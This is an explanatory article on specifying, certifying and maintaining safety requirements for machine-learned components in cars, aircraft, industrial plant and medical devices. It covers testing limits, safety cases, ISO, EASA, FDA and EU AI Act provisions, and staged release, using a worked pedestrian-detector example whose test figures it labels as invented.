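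Redundancy seems to reduce testing time the most, but this depends on the systems failing independently. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and do so independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million. Confirming each system's rate separately takes 30,000 hours of testing. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986 with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

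Testing directly whether two redundant systems fail independently takes as long as the test it was meant to replace. Suppose the first system fails once in 10,000 hours, and the second may fail in at most one of every 10,000 hours in which the first one fails. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 failures of the first system without the second failing in the same hour, which would take 3 × 10⁸ hours. Butler and Finelli used the same kind of reasoning to reject redundancy as a way around their conclusion. Redundancy can still make a system much safer, but engineers have to justify the claimed benefit by explaining why the two systems would not fail for the same reason.

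### Which check fits which requirement

The right check depends on whether engineers can write the requirement as a formula, and on how rare the permitted failures are.

| Requirement | Check that can settle it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A small network's output stays within limits for every input in a range | Formal verification | The verified network is the one that runs, with a margin for rounding |
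| A small controller keeps a vehicle in safe states | Closed-loop proof | The equations of motion match the vehicle |
| Tiny pixel changes do not alter a label | Formal verification, one image at a time | Covers only the chosen images |
| The component tolerates frost or blur as well as people do | Tests against measured human thresholds | The thresholds come from the same kind of image |
| The component misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 in a stated condition | About 30,000 independent test cases without a miss | The cases represent that condition |
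| Outputs arrive by the deadline | Worst-case timing analysis, or measurement if the requirement permits some late outputs | The hardware and the other programs are the same as in use |
| The monitor hands over to the backup in time | Proof of the switching condition and tests on the real vehicle | The monitor's estimate of the situation is accurate |
| The system fails at most once in a million hours | Three million failure-free hours | Conditions match real use and the system does not change |
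| The system fails at most once in 100 million hours | No single check before release | An argument that combines proofs, tests and design |

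## Making the safety argument that standards ask for

No single check before release can show that a car fails at most once in 100 million hours, so engineers have to argue it from proofs, tests and the design together. They set out this argument in a safety case, which consists of claims, the evidence for them and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. It also states the context in which each claim holds and the assumptions the team relies on.

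Hawkins and colleagues draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which many industries use to lay out a safety case as a tree. The top claim in AMLAS is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. One branch below this claim covers the component's development, and another covers its deployment in the system.

### A timing claim and an accuracy claim

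The tree has claims further down that a test can contradict. For example, the car travelling at 40 mph has 0.69 seconds to react to a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. If the other steps take 0.325 seconds and the detector must process six images to find and confirm the pedestrian, it has about 61 ms for each image. The table shows how a team might argue that the detector meets a limit of 60 ms per image and rarely misses pedestrians at 50 metres. The test results are invented.

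| | Timing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finishes each image within 60 ms of receiving it | The detector misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians at 50 metres |
| Context | The car's own computer, with all its other programs running | Daylight, dry roads, the car's own camera |
| Argument | The network performs the same operations on every image, so the tests vary what can slow the computer down | A detector with a higher miss rate would probably have missed more pedestrians in the test |
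| Evidence | The slowest of ten million images took 48 ms | One miss in 5,000 separate encounters |
| Assumption | The tests include the worst load and temperature the computer will face | The encounters are typical of the roads where the car will drive |
| Counter-evidence | On a very hot day, the processor slowed down and some images took 90 ms | The missed pedestrian used a wheelchair, as did only 20 of the 5,000 |

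Without the last row, both claims look sound. One miss in 5,000 encounters supports a miss rate below 0.095% at 95% confidence, just inside the limit. The timing result has 12 ms to spare, although ten million images cover only about 93 hours of driving at 30 images a second.

The counter-evidence changes both claims. At 90 ms per image, the car needs 0.865 seconds to react, which is too long at 40 mph but short enough at 35 mph, where it has 1.28 seconds. The team can limit the timing claim to normal processor speeds and have the car slow down when the processor slows, but the team must then show that the car slows down early enough.

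The missed pedestrian is a bigger problem than the overall rate suggests. The detector missed one pedestrian in 20 encounters with people in wheelchairs, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22% for that group. The team needs a separate claim for people in wheelchairs, and a retrained detector would have to complete about 3,000 encounters with them without a miss to support the same limit.

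### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that wants to release its car could record the missed wheelchair user as an isolated error in a test that the detector passed. Nancy Leveson, who led the development of STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

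The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. The safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

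Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter, focusing them on the main dangers and renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a different remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). As part of the argument, the team records reasons a claim could be false, called defeaters, and must refute each one or justify accepting the remaining risk. In the example, "the detector may miss people in wheelchairs" would be a defeater from the start, and 20 encounters would clearly be too few to refute it.

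Another reply is that prescribed methods have the same weakness, because people can also work through a checklist just to pass. A written argument at least gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases increase or reduce bias. Defeaters will help only if somebody has a reason to look for uncomfortable ones, so the strongest protection is probably a separate team with its own test data, as the National Academies committee recommends.

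### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with timing through the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the hazard it can cause if nothing intervenes. Developers must specify this interval, the safe state the car should reach and how long the car may continue in emergency operation. Because the interval starts with a fault, it would not have applied to the delay in Tempe, where nothing had failed.

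The standard also sets numerical targets, but only for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, these failures must violate a safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the same figure that the lane-centring study used for the whole function. For software, the standard prescribes methods instead of targets, and Salay and Czarnecki showed that many of these methods lose their basis when the software is a learned model.

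ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian against low sun. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, including conditions they do not yet know about. They choose a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, justify it and test against it. If the risk is too high, they can improve the function or restrict where and when it operates.

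ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of ISO document that can later become a full standard. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion piece by the safety architect Sandeep Kumar Bomthapalli, summarises what it adds to ISO 26262:

- a description of the ODD, including sensor limitations, and proof that the car enforces its limits while driving;
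- evidence of where the training data came from, how good they are and whether the model copes with data unlike them;
- evidence that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

Bomthapalli warns that carmakers are already choosing the architecture of cars due in 2027 and 2028 and cannot easily add these features later. A learned detector covered by ISO/PAS 8800 may feed a brake controller covered by ISO 26262, so figures such as the 60 ms limit must be the same for both.

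### Aviation

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. As EASA explained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, Level 1 assists people, Level 2 decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. EASA's current guidance, from 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

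Binding rules are still some way off. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments by September 2026. The proposal contains general standards for Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal is meant to apply them to individual areas of aviation.

A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Aviation's integrity levels, called design assurance levels (DALs), run from E up to A. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers may not use the standard above DAL C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous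 or catastrophic.

The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The draft fills a gap in the existing standards without replacing them, so DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, still largely governs timing. It requires developers to check worst-case execution time, among other things.

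### Industrial plant and medical devices

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the source of the usage levels and technology classes, is guidance only. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It describes ways to switch from an AI component to another function and to keep the component's behaviour within safe limits. These resemble the monitor and backup in the Simplex architecture. The report warns that models can miss rare but critical cases when common ones dominate the data. Developers derive their own acceptance criteria for the stages of acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. If they also apply IEC 61508, its failure targets cover the whole safety function.

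The successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part includes the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. The examples part was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* page.

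For medical devices in the United States, FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes nonbinding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit for review. It covers data management, validation, monitoring after release, and evidence of whether a device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly. It has no dedicated section on response time. For devices that adjust treatment automatically, such as an insulin pump that reacts to a glucose sensor, it refers to separate guidance on closed-loop control.

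The draft sets no minimum accuracy either. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which serves as the benchmark. An AI device can qualify by comparison with a device without AI if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In July 2026 FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, and it has put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its planned guidance. FDA has already finalized its guidance on changes that a manufacturer agrees with FDA in advance.

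### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law but less specific than most of these documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions for use must declare their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article doesn't mention response time.

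*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. An obvious difficulty is that "as resilient as possible" doesn't define how much resilience is enough. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they were still in consultation or final approval in 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

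An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic or electricity supply, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit these requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

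Cars and aircraft are subject to their own EU laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The amendment moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the same group. Regulators are to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for these products, so Article 15 may still affect them indirectly.

### What the documents leave to the developer

None of these documents sets a maximum error rate or response time for a learned component.

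| Document | Timing | Reduced operation | Operating conditions and data | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Time from a fault to the hazard | Safe state and emergency operation | Driving situations; no rules for training data | Targets for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | Developer derives the limit | Restricting the function | Conditions that trigger errors | Developer justifies a risk criterion |
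| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer derives the limit | Enforcing the ODD while driving | ODD, data quality and origin | Developer justifies thresholds |
| EASA guidance and draft ED-324 | Largely left to existing software standards | Monitoring and a conventional backup are options | ODD coverage and data quality | ED-324 stops at DAL C |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No deadline | Switching and supervision | Data compared with the hazard analysis | Developer derives acceptance criteria |
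| FDA draft | No section of its own | Separate guidance for closed-loop devices | Data management, results by patient group | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Backup or fail-safe plans are options | Consistent performance; Article 10 covers data | Provider declares the accuracy |

This is sensible for deadlines because a fixed limit would be wrong for most situations. The calculation that gives 61 ms per image at 40 mph gives about 160 ms at 35 mph. But assessors have to judge each justification, and two assessors may accept different miss rates for the same detector. A weak justification, like the unexplained accuracy of 0.889 in the lane-centring study, can pass if nobody checks the arithmetic.

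### Prescribed process or demonstrated performance

Engineers disagree about whether a developer should earn approval by following a prescribed process or by demonstrating performance. The main argument for process is that tests cannot confirm very low failure rates, so rigorous development is the best available substitute, even though nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. This substitute is weaker for learned models, because a team could document every dataset and review every training run and still produce a detector that misses one wheelchair user in five.

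A measured miss rate would reveal this if the test included enough wheelchair users. But a good score is not enough. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that certification also requires developers to trace each function to a requirement and to show what happens when sensors fail or inputs are invalid, and an average over ordinary flights does neither.

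The draft aviation standard combines the two approaches, somewhat awkwardly. The committee describes a process with objectives that developers must meet, then calls its approach performance-based because safety in machine learning depends on meeting thresholds and accepting some errors. The committee also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the error rate is below the threshold. In Pai's example, a detector may miss a sign in one image out of ten and still meet its requirement.

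The limit at DAL C makes this combination more workable. The committee says the limit protects against the uncertainties of a new technology, but the limit also roughly separates the failure rates that engineers can test from those they cannot. For large aeroplanes, a failure at this level may occur at most about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. To support that with 95% confidence, engineers need 300,000 representative flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would complete them in one year. At DAL A the maximum rate is 10⁻⁹, and the same fleet would need 10,000 years. Developers can therefore base much of the argument on performance at DAL C, but at DAL A they have to rely on process and on an architecture that keeps the aircraft safe when the model is wrong.

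### What a certificate covers

Independent companies, not ISO itself, certify products against ISO standards. In March 2026, one of them, SGS TÜV Saar, issued what the chip-design company Synopsys calls the world's first product certificate for ISO/PAS 8800. Suriyanarayanan (2026) announced it in *World First*, on Synopsys's website, and *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), in Embedded Computing Design, later repeated the company's claims.

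The certified product is a circuit design, not a learned model. It implements MACsec, which protects data on a car's internal Ethernet network from tampering. Suriyanarayanan connects this to AI by noting that a car can brake too late if someone delays, alters or replays its sensor data, even for milliseconds. She writes that the design protects the data while keeping its timing predictable. Customers also receive an AI safety manual, an analysis, a safety argument and the assessment report. Synopsys lists separate certifications for cybersecurity and for functional safety at ASIL B, with ASIL D for systematic faults.

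In the worked example, this certificate could support the timing claim's assumption that images reach the detector unaltered and after a predictable delay. The carmaker would still have to check that its design meets the conditions in the safety manual. The certificate provides no evidence that the detector finishes within 60 ms or recognises a pedestrian at 50 metres, and it does not cover the detector's training data or the car's ODD.

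Suriyanarayanan presents ISO/PAS 8800 as a shift from assessing how a product was built to assessing how it performs in real operation. MACsec is easy to test this way because engineers can specify exactly what it must do with every message. To certify a pedestrian detector, an assessor would have to decide how many wheelchair users the test must include and how many of them the detector may miss.

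## Keeping the requirements valid after release

An assessor accepts one version of the pedestrian detector, running on one computer, for the roads as they were when the team tested it. If any of these changes later, the car may fail a requirement that it met on release day, even though the requirement is the same.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, describe what a team has to recheck with a relation that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in 1997:

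D, S ⊨ R.

The relation D, S ⊨ R means that the requirements R hold whenever the assumptions D about the surroundings are true and the system behaves as described in S. If the surroundings, the system or the requirements change, the team has to check the relation again.

| Change | Signal that reveals it | Requirement to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New surroundings, such as streets full of electric scooters | The monitor flags more unfamiliar images, or near misses cluster around one kind of road user | The ODD, and the amount of data for each condition |
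| A new camera | Familiar objects cover a different number of pixels, or camera and lidar positions disagree | The range of object sizes in pixels, and the tolerated frost or blur |
| Retraining | The model gives different answers to stored test images | The miss rate in each condition, the limit on runs of errors, and the monitor's thresholds |
| A software update that slows the computer | The slowest response times rise while the answers stay the same | The deadline, and the speed limit that depends on it |
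| A revised standard | A clause in the new edition has no matching evidence | The acceptance criteria and the safety argument |

A slower computer is easy to overlook because accuracy tests do not reveal it, as Swami's experiment with a busy processor showed.

The surroundings also include the size of the fleet, which had grown since Waymo introduced its confirmation check at dark traffic signals.

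### What developers report

Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that shortcuts cause later. Requirements debt is the part that comes from incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied it by interviewing three researchers and 13 practitioners from the car industry for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They report 13 companies, but their table of interviewees lists only 11.

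Models, sensors and standards reportedly change faster than the documents that describe them. Software updates outpace the tests, and after a sensor upgrade, teams may postpone recalibrating the software that combines sensor data. An engineering manager at the supplier Aptiv said that individual countries now adjust the Euro NCAP crash-safety tests, so a company has to maintain several versions of its requirements.

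Saeeda and Abraham also report that shifting targets for accuracy and latency make it hard to keep a stable baseline across releases. A machine-learning engineer at Cruise said the main requirement was that a more important improvement elsewhere must justify any regression. An associate professor considered reliability and robustness important even in a system running at 1 Hz. One result a second is far too slow for a car at 40 mph. The engineer's rule is reasonable for qualities that are better than their safety limits require, but it must not let a team miss a deadline in exchange for better accuracy.

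The study names kinds of debt but gives little evidence of how common they are. It uses the term "timing debt" for outdated response-time requirements, but the supporting quotation only explains that engineers calculate reaction time from speed and stopping distance. The category for outdated test evidence is based on a remark about future quantum computers. Nobody counted the outdated requirements or checked whether any had contributed to a failure.

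*Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, covers quality requirements such as accuracy, reliability and maintainability. It includes ten interviews and a survey from 2021 and 2022 with 30 usable responses. Of the survey participants, 72% focused on defining such requirements for the whole system, 17% for the model and 11% for the data. A team with requirements only for the whole system will find it hard to judge a new dataset or model before building it into the car.

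Habibullah also estimated the number of relevant publications on each quality, with about 980 on fairness, 42 on maintainability and 21 on traceability. He found none on retrainability, which one of his interviewees had called important. This is partly due to the search term, because researchers study retraining under other names.

A larger review, *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap. It classified 126 studies published up to July 2023, many of them under several topics. Requirements analysis appeared in 104 studies and elicitation, the work of finding out what people need, in 87. Only 16 covered the requirements process, and only four covered tools. The review concludes that research still neglects how to manage the process as a whole.

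That count is three years old, but *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (October 2026) still cites the study behind it as the broader of two overviews of the field. Newer reviews fill only part of the gap. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 approaches to turning a business problem into a machine-learning specification, which happens long before release. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) draws 34 guidelines from 60 studies, including continuous monitoring for changes in data and behaviour. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveys practitioners about the EU AI Act because there was little evidence on how companies validate the requirements they derive from it.

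### REAL: revising requirements after a failure

Bennaceur and colleagues were due to present a framework called REAL on 21 August 2026 at RE 2026, a requirements engineering conference. REAL treats a failure as evidence that D, S and R do not fit together, and gives engineers a procedure to decide which of them to change.

A program generates simulated driving scenes from a grammar, which is a set of rules listing the permitted pedestrians, surroundings and behaviour. It favours scenes that lead to a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. Engineers discard failures outside the operational design domain (ODD) and group the rest by cause, such as pedestrians who appear too small in the image. They can then change the system, make the requirement more precise or state a missing assumption, such as a limit on fog. They search again afterwards because a repair may cause new failures.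 Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that this cycle may never end.

Researchers tried REAL on a simulated car with automatic braking, using 5 to 25 runs per set-up. The car consistently failed to brake for children, so they tested several repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking persisted at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
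| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | The detector's confidence rose by less than 5% |
| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

The last figure comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so the true collision rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. Bennaceur and colleagues do not report how often the car braked unnecessarily after this repair, and a 30% threshold would probably make unnecessary braking more common. The 1,000 examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned how that simulator draws children.

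They blame the larger detector's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 ms per image. At 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 ms. Even over ten images, the extra distance would be 22 centimetres, so something else probably contributed.

No practitioners took part, the repairs are standard techniques, and the researchers did not compare REAL with another process. The evaluation therefore shows that engineers can carry out the procedure, but not that it works better than ordinary testing and repair. The researchers report the retrained detector's results only for fog and for scenes that had failed before, so before a release, a team would have to repeat the scenes that the old detector had passed.

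### A retrained model that is 20 ms slower

The pedestrian detector from the worked safety argument missed one of 20 people in wheelchairs. Suppose its team collects more images of wheelchair users and trains a larger network on them. Retraining the same network would hardly change its speed, but the larger network takes 20 ms longer per image.

The team starts with an impact analysis, following the trace links from the model to everything that depends on it. The links lead to the miss rate, the deadline, the number of images needed to confirm a pedestrian, the false-alarm limit and the reduced speed for hot days. Dependencies through data files are easy to miss, so Habibullah extended a standard measure of the connections between pieces of code to include data files and models.

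The team then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find what has become worse. They measure accuracy and timing on the car's own computer with all its other programs running. These results are invented, and the reaction times are for the slowest response.

| | Old version | New version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users missed | 1 of 20 | 0 of 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average time per image | 35 ms | 55 ms | None |
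| Slowest time per image | 48 ms | 68 ms | 60 ms |
| Reaction time at 40 mph | 0.61 s | 0.73 s | 0.69 s |
| Reaction time at 35 mph with an overheated computer | 0.87 s | 1.09 s | 1.28 s |

The car needs six images to find and confirm a pedestrian. The steps other than detection take 0.325 seconds, which leaves 0.367 seconds for processing images. At its slowest, the old version can process seven images in that time, but the new one can process only five. Better accuracy cannot compensate for this, and neither can recognising people from farther away if someone steps out from behind a van 50 metres ahead. A team that measured only averages would still approve the update, because its average of 55 ms is below the 60 ms limit.

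The team has several ways to respond:

- It can confirm a pedestrian with five images instead of six, which cuts the reaction time to 0.67 seconds. If errors are independent, a detector with false detections in 1% of images would have to reduce them to 0.4% to keep the same false-alarm rate.
- It can compress the network to make it faster, then repeat the accuracy tests.
- It can limit the car to 39 mph, which gives it 0.80 seconds to react.
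- It can keep the old version, which may miss up to 22% of wheelchair users.

Lowering the speed limit by 1 mph is the best choice here. It raises the time limit per image to 79 ms and requires no new claim about the detector, though the team must test that the planning software enforces the lower speed limit.

If the team released the update at 40 mph anyway, the extra 0.04 seconds would use only 0.7 metres of the 5-metre safety margin, but seven such exceptions would use up the whole margin.

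### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

In a staged release, the team installs the new version in a few cars first. Suppose it chooses 100 cars that each drive two hours a day. At 30 images a second, they process 21.6 million images on the first day, more than twice as many as the original timing test. But if each car meets a wheelchair user once in 100 hours, the group meets only two a day and would need about four years to repeat the 3,000 test encounters. A staged release therefore checks timing well but rare misses poorly, so the team must test for those misses beforehand.

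Misses are hard to monitor because a car cannot report a pedestrian it never detected. The team can look for cases where a lidar-based backup braked but the learned detector had reported nothing. Recordings can also show how late the detector detected a pedestrian.

Before the release begins, the team should set the thresholds for stopping it. Suppose the old version braked unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours. The 100 cars drive 2,000 hours in ten days, so the team expects two such events and decides to stop at six. If the rate has not changed, the chance of reaching six is less than 2%. If the new version brakes unnecessarily five times as often, the chance is 93%. A team that chooses a threshold after seeing five events may find reasons not to count some of them. For timing, a single image that takes more than 79 ms at normal processor speed is enough to stop the release, because the tests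 had ruled it out.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Each car needs a stored copy of that version and should switch to it only while parked. The previous version's restrictions must also be restored. Rollback is not automatically safe, because it brings back the previous version's weakness in detecting wheelchair users. It may also become impossible after a workshop fits a new camera, because the old model may not work with the new images.

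### Frequent updates and older evidence

Frequent updates limit how much evidence a team can collect about any one version. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day completes 60,000 hours a month. If the team updates the model every month and restarts the count each time, even ten years without a failure would only let it claim at most one failure in 20,000 hours for each version, at 95% confidence. With one update a year, a failure-free year would support a claim of at most one in about 240,000 hours.

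Updating less often leaves vehicles with known faults on the road for longer. A detector that misses wheelchair users should not stay in use for a year just to improve its other statistics. Urgent safety fixes and new features therefore need separate schedules. Regulators can shorten the delay by agreeing to some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

Teams can reuse some older evidence after a model update. Tests of an unchanged backup controller and monitor remain valid within the conditions tested, but their record on the road is harder to reuse because the new model may bring the car into different dangerous situations. The team can also run both versions on old recordings and examine every difference. Matching outputs support the new version in those scenes, but if the new version would have braked earlier, the recording cannot show what would have happened next.

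Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register that lists overdue checks, trace links that record versions, and a safety case that the team updates with each retraining. They did not test these measures. A register will achieve little unless the company decides which entries block a release. In the detector example, "slowest response not yet measured on the car's computer" should block a release, while an outdated description of the passenger display could wait.
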